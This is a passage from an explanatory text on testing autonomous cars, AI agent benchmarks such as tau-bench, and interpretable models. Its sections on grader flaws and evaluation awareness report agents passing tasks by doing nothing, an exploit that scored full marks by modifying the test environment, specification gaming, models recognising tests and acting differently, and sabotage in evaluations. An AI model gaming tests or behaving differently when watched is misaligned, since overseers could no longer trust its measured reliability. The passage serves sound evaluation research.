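In the main simulation, a car drove 400 metres along a two-lane motorway, and the test ended when the crash rate was known to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. Random sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision, since (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30. Natural traffic produced 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, so the test would take 190 million runs. The trained traffic caused 3.2 crashes per thousand runs and, after weighting, needed 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. For drives of 25 kilometres, where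 a crash has more time to happen, it needed about 940 times fewer runs than natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, compared with a calculated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. In simulation, the weighted crash rates matched those in natural traffic, so the correction works. But the "natural" traffic was a simulation built from driving data, so the match doesn't show that either rate holds on a public road.

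### Learned simulators and generated scenarios

Programmers build a conventional simulator from explicit models of roads, sensors and vehicle motion. A learned world model can serve as a simulator instead. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will continue after each action of the vehicle. Related methods reconstruct recorded streets in three dimensions or make a conventional simulator's images look like camera footage. These methods can make tests look much more realistic. But Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a sensor reading remains synthetic even if the model that produced it learned from real measurements.

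Rare failures are hard for learned simulators to reproduce because recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes. A search for crashes therefore pushes the simulator towards situations that its training data barely covers. The search may then mistake an error in the simulated world, such as a vehicle that fades from view, for a failure of the car. A learned simulator also may not represent friction as a single number that engineers can check, as they can in a conventional simulator.

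Language models can also supply scenarios. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe two tools that do this. TARGET translates written traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result against that language's definition, and then looks for a route and parameter values that test the rule. SAFE does something similar with accident reports, including their road sketches. Zheng and colleagues treat the language model's output as a candidate that needs independent checking, which is sensible because a misread rule would produce a test that runs without errors but checks the wrong thing.

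### Tests without a known right answer

A collision is an obvious failure, but often no one can say exactly how far a car should steer at a given moment. Metamorphic tests, such as changing a patient's name to check that the urgency score stays the same, also work for steering, though the steering output often has to change in a known way.

For example, if a camera image of an empty, unmarked road is flipped left to right, the correct steering angle should flip too. Suppose the software steers 4 degrees left for the original image and 1 degree right for the mirror image. Flipping the second angle back gives 1 degree left, which is 3 degrees from the first. At least one of the two angles must therefore be wrong by 1.5 degrees or more, whatever the correct angle is.

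Some relations set only a limit. A car's stopping distance should not be shorter on a wet road than on a dry one, and light rain should not change its steering by more than a small tolerance. The tester has to make sure that the relation is valid. For example, flipping an image of a busy road puts the traffic on the wrong side, so it is not an error if the car reacts differently to the flipped image.

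*Fail2Drive* (2026), a test set for driving software, also uses pairs. It matches each unfamiliar route with a familiar one that has the same location and traffic and differs in only one feature. If the car handles the familiar route but fails the unfamiliar one, the tester knows which change was responsible. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results carry over to real roads.

### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

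A simulator can miss failures that the real system has, or report failures that don't occur in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

Fremont and colleagues tested whether the results of their pedestrian simulation held in the real world by repeating safe and unsafe cases on a test track in California, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track.

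The second figure still allows for many missed failures, because safe runs usually far outnumber unsafe ones. In the importance-sampling example, the pedestrian stepped out in 5,000 runs, of which 500 failed and 4,500 passed. At the track study's rates, about 310 of the 500 failed runs would also fail in reality, as would about 300 of the 4,500 that passed. The simulation would therefore miss nearly half of the real failures. This is only an illustration, since the researchers selected representative cases for the track and tested a single scenario.

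Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car on indoor tracks to look for the cause of such mismatches. One of the two driving systems they tested was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and a separate planner to steer around them. They ran matching scenarios with the real car, in pure simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, and in "mixed reality", where software inserted virtual objects into real sensor data. No run failed on an easy layout. The numbers of failed runs on a harder layout and in an unfamiliar room were as follows.

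| Test | Real car | Pure simulation | Simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard layout, camera system | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard layout, depth-sensor system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera system | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, depth-sensor system | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation overstated the risk of failure in the first row and understated it in the next two. To find the source of the depth-sensor failures, the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so its errors had come from perception, which the simulation had made too easy. The simulated car also travelled 30 per cent too far under the same throttle commands, but this mattered less for the failures.

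These are small samples from a model car. If the true failure rates were equal, a split as extreme as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, and one as extreme as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 about 8 per cent of the time. The experiment with true obstacle positions makes the second result more credible than the count alone does.

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, also named lighting, shadows and reflections among the things that are expensive or difficult to simulate. A simulator may therefore be good enough to test how a car plans its route around a pedestrian, but not to test whether the car detects the pedestrian.

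Researchers rarely measure how often simulated and real-world tests reach the same verdict, which is what testers most need to know. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or perception, for instance whether simulated images resemble real ones, but more realistic images don't guarantee more accurate verdicts. Only 8 report pass/fail or disengagement rates.

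### Simulators that disagree

Testers can compare simulators with each other even without a real car. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software in three simulators, each time on the same 70-metre road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

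Their remedy is to search with two simulators at once, favouring roads that come close to causing a failure in both. They counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three simulators. By this standard, 70 per cent of the failures from the joint search were valid, compared with 47 per cent from searches with a single simulator. An older method, which searches separately in two simulators and then merges the results, reached 65 per cent.

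Simulators can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a simplification, such as sensors that work better than real ones. A joint search also reduces only false alarms. It would not keep a road where the car passes in every simulator but would fail in reality, and it may even discard a real failure that only one simulator was accurate enough to reproduce.

Repeating a test in the same simulator can also change its result. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1 and 5 per cent of tests gave different verdicts when repeated, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), one cause is concurrency, where parts of the software run at the same time and their relative timing varies. This is a problem for seed-based adaptive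 stress testing, which needs the same seeds to produce the same run. It also affects metamorphic tests. If two runs of an identical scenario can differ by 2 degrees of steering, a difference of 2 degrees between related scenarios is not evidence of a fault. Testers therefore need to repeat important runs and measure the spread before they set a tolerance.

### Scenarios outside the model

A search can vary only the parameters that someone has defined. In the pedestrian scenario of Fremont and colleagues, no combination of the three parameters produces a child who runs or someone who turns back halfway, so the software could pass every possible test and still hit either of them. More computing time or a better search algorithm wouldn't reveal these failures.

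The same limit applies to failure rates from importance sampling, which cover only the events in the traffic model. A standard scheme divides driving scenarios into six layers, and Feng and colleagues modelled mainly two, road geometry and moving objects. They left out weather, among other layers, so their crash rates don't include crashes caused by ice. They suggest adding such layers with more driving data and expert knowledge, but rare conditions are also rare in the data, so their probabilities are hard to estimate.

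Accident reports and traffic rules can suggest parameters that engineers hadn't thought of. They are less helpful with failures peculiar to AI, such as mistaking a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist, because most reports describe the mistakes of human drivers. Engineers usually learn about such cases from driving on real roads, and can then add them to the simulator and search for variations.

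## Test environments for AI agents

Developers test AI agents in simulated offices, with records, software tools and customers, so that a mistake such as refunding the wrong booking doesn't cost anyone money. Pan and colleagues mention several incidents in 2026 in which agents nevertheless acted on real systems outside their test environments.

Tau-bench, one of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used to score reliability, is simple enough to examine part by part. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built two versions of it in *τ-bench*, one for an airline and one for an online shop.

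### Inside tau-bench

The database holds the simulated company's records. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access the database only through tools, small programs that look up or change records. A written policy sets the rules, for instance that customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The tools enforce some of these rules. For example, they reject a payment method that isn't on the customer's file. The agent has to apply other rules itself. When it books a flight, it must work out how many bags the customer has to pay for, and the booking tool will accept a wrong number.

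A second language model plays the customer. It gets a hidden instruction describing who the customer is and what they want, and it sees only the conversation, not the agent's tool calls. In one of the shop's tasks it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts.

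A successful agent might handle the request like this:

1. It looks up the order and finds that the bottle cost $54.04.
2. It looks up cheaper beds and chairs and works out that the exchange would save $41.64.
3. It tells Davis that the policy allows only one of the two, and gives both amounts.
4. Davis chooses the return and confirms it.
5. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card, and the order's status changes to "return requested".

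When the conversation ends, a grading program calculates

score = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Each is 0 otherwise. The agent may look things up in any order and choose its own words, but it fails if it also exchanges the chair or omits the second amount.

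This grader is fast and needs no human judgement, but it doesn't check how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, and still pass. The text check is also weak, because it would pass an agent that told Davis the exchange would cost her an extra $41.64.

### Faults, new formats and rewording

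One conversation under ideal conditions shows little about how an agent handles a failing server or a customer who makes typos, so Rabanser and colleagues reran their tasks with three kinds of changes.

Software between the agent and its tools injects faults by sometimes returning an error in place of the real answer. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures make up 90 per cent of the faults. An agent can recognise these as faults, so they show whether it tries again, finds another route or gives up. Truncated and empty answers are more dangerous, because an agent that receives an empty list of bookings may tell the customer that there are none. But they make up only 7 per cent of the faults, and most faults disappear on a retry, so an agent receives one in only about 1 in 700 calls. The test therefore shows very little about how agents handle silent errors.

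The software changes the format by renaming fields and rewriting values. For example, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM. It translates the agent's calls back before they reach the database, so the correct outcome stays the same. If an agent fails only after the renaming, it was relying on particular labels and may fail again when a real supplier updates its software.

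The language model GPT-4o rewords each request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A drop in accuracy shows that the agent depends on tidy wording only if the new version still asks for the same thing, and some of the published examples don't. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent has two fewer steps to work out. In an airline example, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me", and an agent could fail because it reasonably took these for hand luggage.

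### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every tau-bench task by hand in *SABER* and found that many of the answer keys were wrong. In one shop task, the key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, the key required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

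Other tasks were too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file asks to pay with "the credit card", and the grader accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked detail. They estimate that the benchmark's flaws capped airline scores at roughly 70 per cent, and released a corrected version of the benchmark.

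| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

The original scores are too close to rank the models. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 moves from last place to first, 20 points ahead of Qwen3. Part of the improvement comes from clearer instructions rather than better answer keys.

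Citing this audit, Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, leaving 26 in their study. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the discarded tasks request actions that are impossible because the dates have passed. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose and agents looked much better calibrated, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that repeats the same correct answer is marked wrong every time if the key is wrong. Some of the remaining tasks may also be faulty. If 31 of the 50 tasks had instructions that were too vague, at least seven of those must be among the 26.

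### Passing without doing the task

Graders can also make agents look better than they are. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38 per cent of tau-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The grader therefore passes both an agent that checked the rules and refused and one that did nothing.

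The benchmark's successor, tau2-bench, has the same problem. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited 146 of its tasks and found 23 that give full marks for doing nothing. Another 33 accept at least one near-miss, a correct solution with one step left out or one value slightly off. On those 33 tasks, the grader rejected only 53 per cent of near-misses on average.

An agent may also tamper with the test. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 per cent on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify. Better reasoning is unlikely to remove the problem by itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied a lot between models.

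Some agents complete the task but also do something nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) includes requests such as moving a meeting to 11 o'clock, where the agent must not also send new invitations to outside partners. A grader that checked only the meeting's new time would miss the extra invitations.

### Auditing the grader

Testers can find many of these errors by grading attempts whose correctness they already know. For each tau2-bench task, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the grader accepted the reference solution and equivalent versions of it, and rejected near-misses and an agent that did nothing. Only 89 of the 146 tasks passed. Even on those tasks, the grader could still misjudge attempts that the auditors did not think of.

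If a language model does the grading, auditors should also submit the same answer twice to check whether the verdict changes. In one benchmark of 500 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the grading model changed its verdict on an identical answer in 72 tasks and rejected correct paraphrases in 47.

Zhu and colleagues turned such checks into a checklist for judging mainly whether a task requires the ability it is meant to measure and whether a pass means that the agent succeeded. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws of the first kind, seven of the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Using the checklist to improve a cybersecurity benchmark reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. This is good evidence that audits matter, but it comes from only one benchmark.

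Language models can do part of the audit, though they raise many false alarms. One model reported 723 suspected defects in the graders for 82 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Only 158 remained after a check that the cited code existed and a second model's attempt to refute each finding. Zhang and colleagues ran counterexamples for 70 findings and confirmed 36. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' computers.

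They also had a language model write new graders. On tau2-bench, these agreed fairly well with the official verdicts, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, they accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. The official graders' defects mostly let bad work through, while the machine-written graders mostly erred by rejecting good work. Rejecting good work is the safer error in a critical decision, but a grader that fails most correct solutions is no use for measuring reliability.

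### How the setup changes the score

The same model can get different scores with a different scaffold, the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues cite results from Agents' Last Exam in which switching between competitive scaffolds changed the same model's overall pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 percentage points, about a third of the spread between models. A hospital would therefore need a score measured with the scaffold it plans to use.

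Faults in the test equipment can look like faults in the model. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), a missing feature on the test computer made one step fail in all 33 baseline trials that reached it. This made the models look worse than they were and could have exaggerated the benefit of the extra instructions the researchers were testing.

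The simulated customer makes mistakes too. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, records them separately so that they aren't counted as the agent's. A typical one is inventing a postcode that isn't in the customer's instructions.

The tasks also change. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, the 2026 version of tau-bench contains more than 75 task fixes, so a score means little unless the tester states the version.

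### Models that recognise a test

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 of them from tests, and asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The AUROC for ranking test records above real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

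In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which nine models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent runs. The two studies used different records, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much models improved between the studies.

These figures measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections and may not resemble a company's traffic.

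Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses many cases in which the model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests when asked after the interaction, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

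The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. The most direct evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), an experiment on whether models' own values skew their answers. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested, the bias fell in almost all of them. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation, and the hazards that look most artificial may also be the easiest to refuse. In one episode a model suspected a test, decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they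 were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Test results for unsafe or biased behaviour may be somewhat too favourable. This is less clear for ordinary mistakes, because an agent that miscalculates a refund may do so whether or not it suspects it is being tested.

The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Developers can take the openings of real conversations, remove personal details, and let a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared this method with conventional tests, using GPT-5.2. Signs that the model thought it was being tested were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in conventional alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive conduct, than in real use. In the simulated conversations, the frequency of these signs was within a factor of 2.6 of that in real use. But the method requires access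 to private conversations and covers only the kinds of request that users already make.

Unrealistic tests can also exaggerate bad behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

### Repeated runs and generated tasks

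A single run per task hides inconsistent agents. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k attempts. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five, pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.6. GPT-4o solved about 61 per cent of the shop tasks in a single attempt but only about 25 per cent in all of eight. If every task had the same 61 per cent chance, the second figure would be about 2 per cent, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

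Newer models still solve fewer tasks consistently than on a single attempt. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 16 attempts at each of 84 game-development tasks. The best model solved 51.7 per cent of tasks on a single attempt and 39.4 per cent five times out of five.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the answer key is wrong or the agent has seen the answers. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating tasks from templates, so that testers can change names, dates, data formats and fault rates for each test. An agent then can't look up the answers online. This is plausible, but their study used fixed tasks, so it provides no evidence that templates work. An error in a template would also spread to every task made from it.

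Tasks generated from shared templates also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* makes 201 tasks from 47 templates and treats the templates, not the tasks, as the independent units in its statistics. If an agent passed all 201 tasks, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on its failure rate of 1.5 per cent if the tasks were independent, but 6.4 per cent if all the tasks from one template succeed or fail together.

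Evaluators can also keep test data secret to prevent models from obtaining the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, started its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme in July 2026. The programme tests volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks cover image analysis, not the work of agents.

### NIST's draft evaluation procedure

Benchmarks like tau-bench test every agent on the same tasks, but an airline wants to know whether a particular agent will handle that airline's refunds. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a procedure for designing a test to answer that kind of question. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 6 October.

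Pan and colleagues divide the procedure into four stages: setting objectives, constructing an evaluation for the context, taking the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. The evaluation consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", or groups of related things to measure. For example, an airline could use conversations with simulated customers as one Event and the same conversations with injected faults as another. It could then group the results under Blocks such as refund accuracy and policy compliance.

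In the fourth stage, the airline can check its grader, for instance by running an agent that does nothing and counting the tasks it passes. NIST supports the draft with a worked example and practical guidance. These can help an organisation carry out the procedure, but they are not evidence that it produces more accurate results than the tests organisations already run.

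## Decision rules that a person can read

People can find some errors by reading a model's decision rule, without running a test. A model is interpretable if a person can read its whole rule and work through it by hand. The main kinds of interpretable model are scoring systems, sparse decision trees and generalised additive models. All three work on tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age, blood pressure or number of previous arrests.

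### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives points for a few facts about a case and converts the total into a risk. A panel of experts designed one such system, CHADS₂, to assess the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. An 80-year-old with diabetes scores 2, which means a risk of 4 per cent. If that person has also had a stroke, the score is 4 and the risk is 8.5 per cent.

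An algorithm can also choose the factors and points from past cases. RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, starts from a table of factors and known outcomes. It adds up a case's points and a fixed offset to get a score s, and converts this into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the user subtracts an offset of 3 from the points to get s. Two points give s = −1 and a risk of 1/(1 + 2.72), or 27 per cent. Four points give s = 1 and a risk of 73 per cent.

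To fit the model, the algorithm looks for the points that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of factors with non-zero points)

where n is the number of past cases and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened in case i and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the logistic loss, which is large when the model is confident and wrong. A case with s = −1 adds 0.31 to the sum if the event doesn't happen and 1.31 if it does. The second part keeps the score short, because the algorithm drops any factor that lowers the average loss by less than C₀.

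The points must be whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5. This makes them easy to add up, but the best combination is hard to find because 20 possible factors allow 11²⁰ combinations (about 7 × 10²⁰). Many developers fit ordinary weights and round them, which can make the predicted risks less accurate. RiskSLIM instead splits the combinations into groups and discards the groups that provably don't contain the best one. On an artificial dataset with 20 factors and 50,000 cases, it found a good score in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

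The search ends with a proof that no other score within the same limits fits the past cases better. If the score still performs badly on them, the limits are too strict. A later method, *FasterRisk* (2022), doesn't provide this proof, but within minutes it produces a collection of scores that fit almost equally well, so doctors can choose the one that makes the most medical sense.

### Sparse decision trees

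A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A rule list is a simple form of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS derived from criminal records in Florida. It predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
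2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 22-year-old with two earlier offences, the first rule doesn't apply and the second predicts an arrest. The prediction changes when the person turns 24, even if nothing else about them has. A defence lawyer can see this from the rules and challenge it.

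CORELS minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older algorithms pick the best question at each step and never reconsider it, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would do. Searching every combination takes too long for large trees. The method in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) therefore searches thoroughly only for the first few questions and picks the later ones step by step, because a poor choice later in the tree does less damage.

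### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model has a curve for each factor instead of a fixed number of points, so risk can stay level until the age of 50 and then climb. Some versions add surfaces for pairs of factors that matter in combination:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The conversion from score to risk is the same as in RiskSLIM. To follow one decision, a person reads a value off each curve and adds the values up. In the pneumonia model from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. An age of 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. A patient with both who is otherwise average has a score of about −0.85 and a 30 per cent risk.

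Caruana and colleagues built each curve from many small decision trees that use only one factor. They then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of factors by how much each could reduce the remaining error, and kept ten. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this type.

Additive models are harder to read than scores. The pneumonia model has 56 curves and surfaces. Another model in the same study, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456. Nobody will check all 4,456, but a doctor can sort them by how much they affect one patient's predicted risk and read the top few. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even a single surface is often too irregular to compare with medical knowledge, and proposes limiting each surface to a simple bell-like shape.

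### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the factors. But a rule-based model trained on the same data contained the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American science association AAAS, the project's doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real.

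Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients were less likely to die than others. The records couldn't show how many of them would have died without this care. A hospital that followed the model would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that made their risk low.

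An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. Suppose 5 per cent of patients with asthma die if they receive intensive care and 20 per cent die if they don't. A model that predicts 5 per cent looks perfectly calibrated on the test patients because they also received intensive care. But the decision to admit a patient depends on the risk without that care, which the model understates by a factor of four.

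The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received faster care and therefore appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma directly.

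Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The original team hadn't noticed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma one. A doctor can set the curve for any of these conditions to zero or redraw it. The new curve is based on medical judgement, since the data don't show how these patients would do without early care.

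Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Some patterns are hard to judge even when they are visible. The risk curve jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether this is because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or is an artifact of how the model was fitted.

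### The argument against explaining opaque models

Many developers keep an opaque model and add a second, simpler one to explain its outputs. Rudin argues that for critical decisions they should use an interpretable model from the start. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it. If the explanation matches in only 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which those are.

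An explanation can also match a model's output but give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS used only those two. With images, the explanation is often a map of the areas that influenced the network. In one case the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost identical, so they didn't show why the network preferred either label.

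Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent for the three inputs of the CORELS list. The two models made similarly accurate predictions in Florida data. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge could spot that omission at once if the formula were public.

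Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist for many problems, because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection probably includes a simple one. No particular problem is guaranteed to have such a model, so Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain critical decisions only where an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would make vendors report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would require little of vendors and let buyers see what they gain from the opaque model.

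Two practical objections to interpretable models are that they take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. Rudin accepts both points but considers the effort small compared with the harm a flawed decision can cause.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model, which had an AUROC of 0.917, with an additive model, which had 0.900. Predictors built from explanations of the opaque model lost little accuracy, so a user could keep the better model and still learn most of what the additive model would have shown. These results are averages, however, and a patient needs the explanation to be right in their own case. The paper also reports that the obvious way to read one tool's output reversed every explanation. The error was caught during development, but it shows that explanations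 need debugging as well as the model.

Rudin also goes too far in claiming that a poor explanation makes the opaque model itself untrustworthy. A hospital can measure a model's error rate without understanding how the model works. The pneumonia case shows that this isn't enough when the test data contain the same distortion as the training data. The case for readable models is much stronger where outcomes depend on earlier decisions, as they do in medicine, lending and bail, because such distortion is likely.

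### What readability costs in accuracy

On tabular data, the loss in performance from using readable rules is often small but rarely zero. The four comparisons below use AUROC. The second comes from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), and the third, an average over 24 real-world datasets, comes from *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026).

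| Comparison | Additive model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Cardiovascular screening | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| 24 real-world datasets | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | 0.900 | 0.917 |

In the last row, the additive model would correctly order 17 fewer of every 1,000 pairs. The pneumonia comparison is the least informative, because it is from 2015 and its opaque models were all collections of decision trees.

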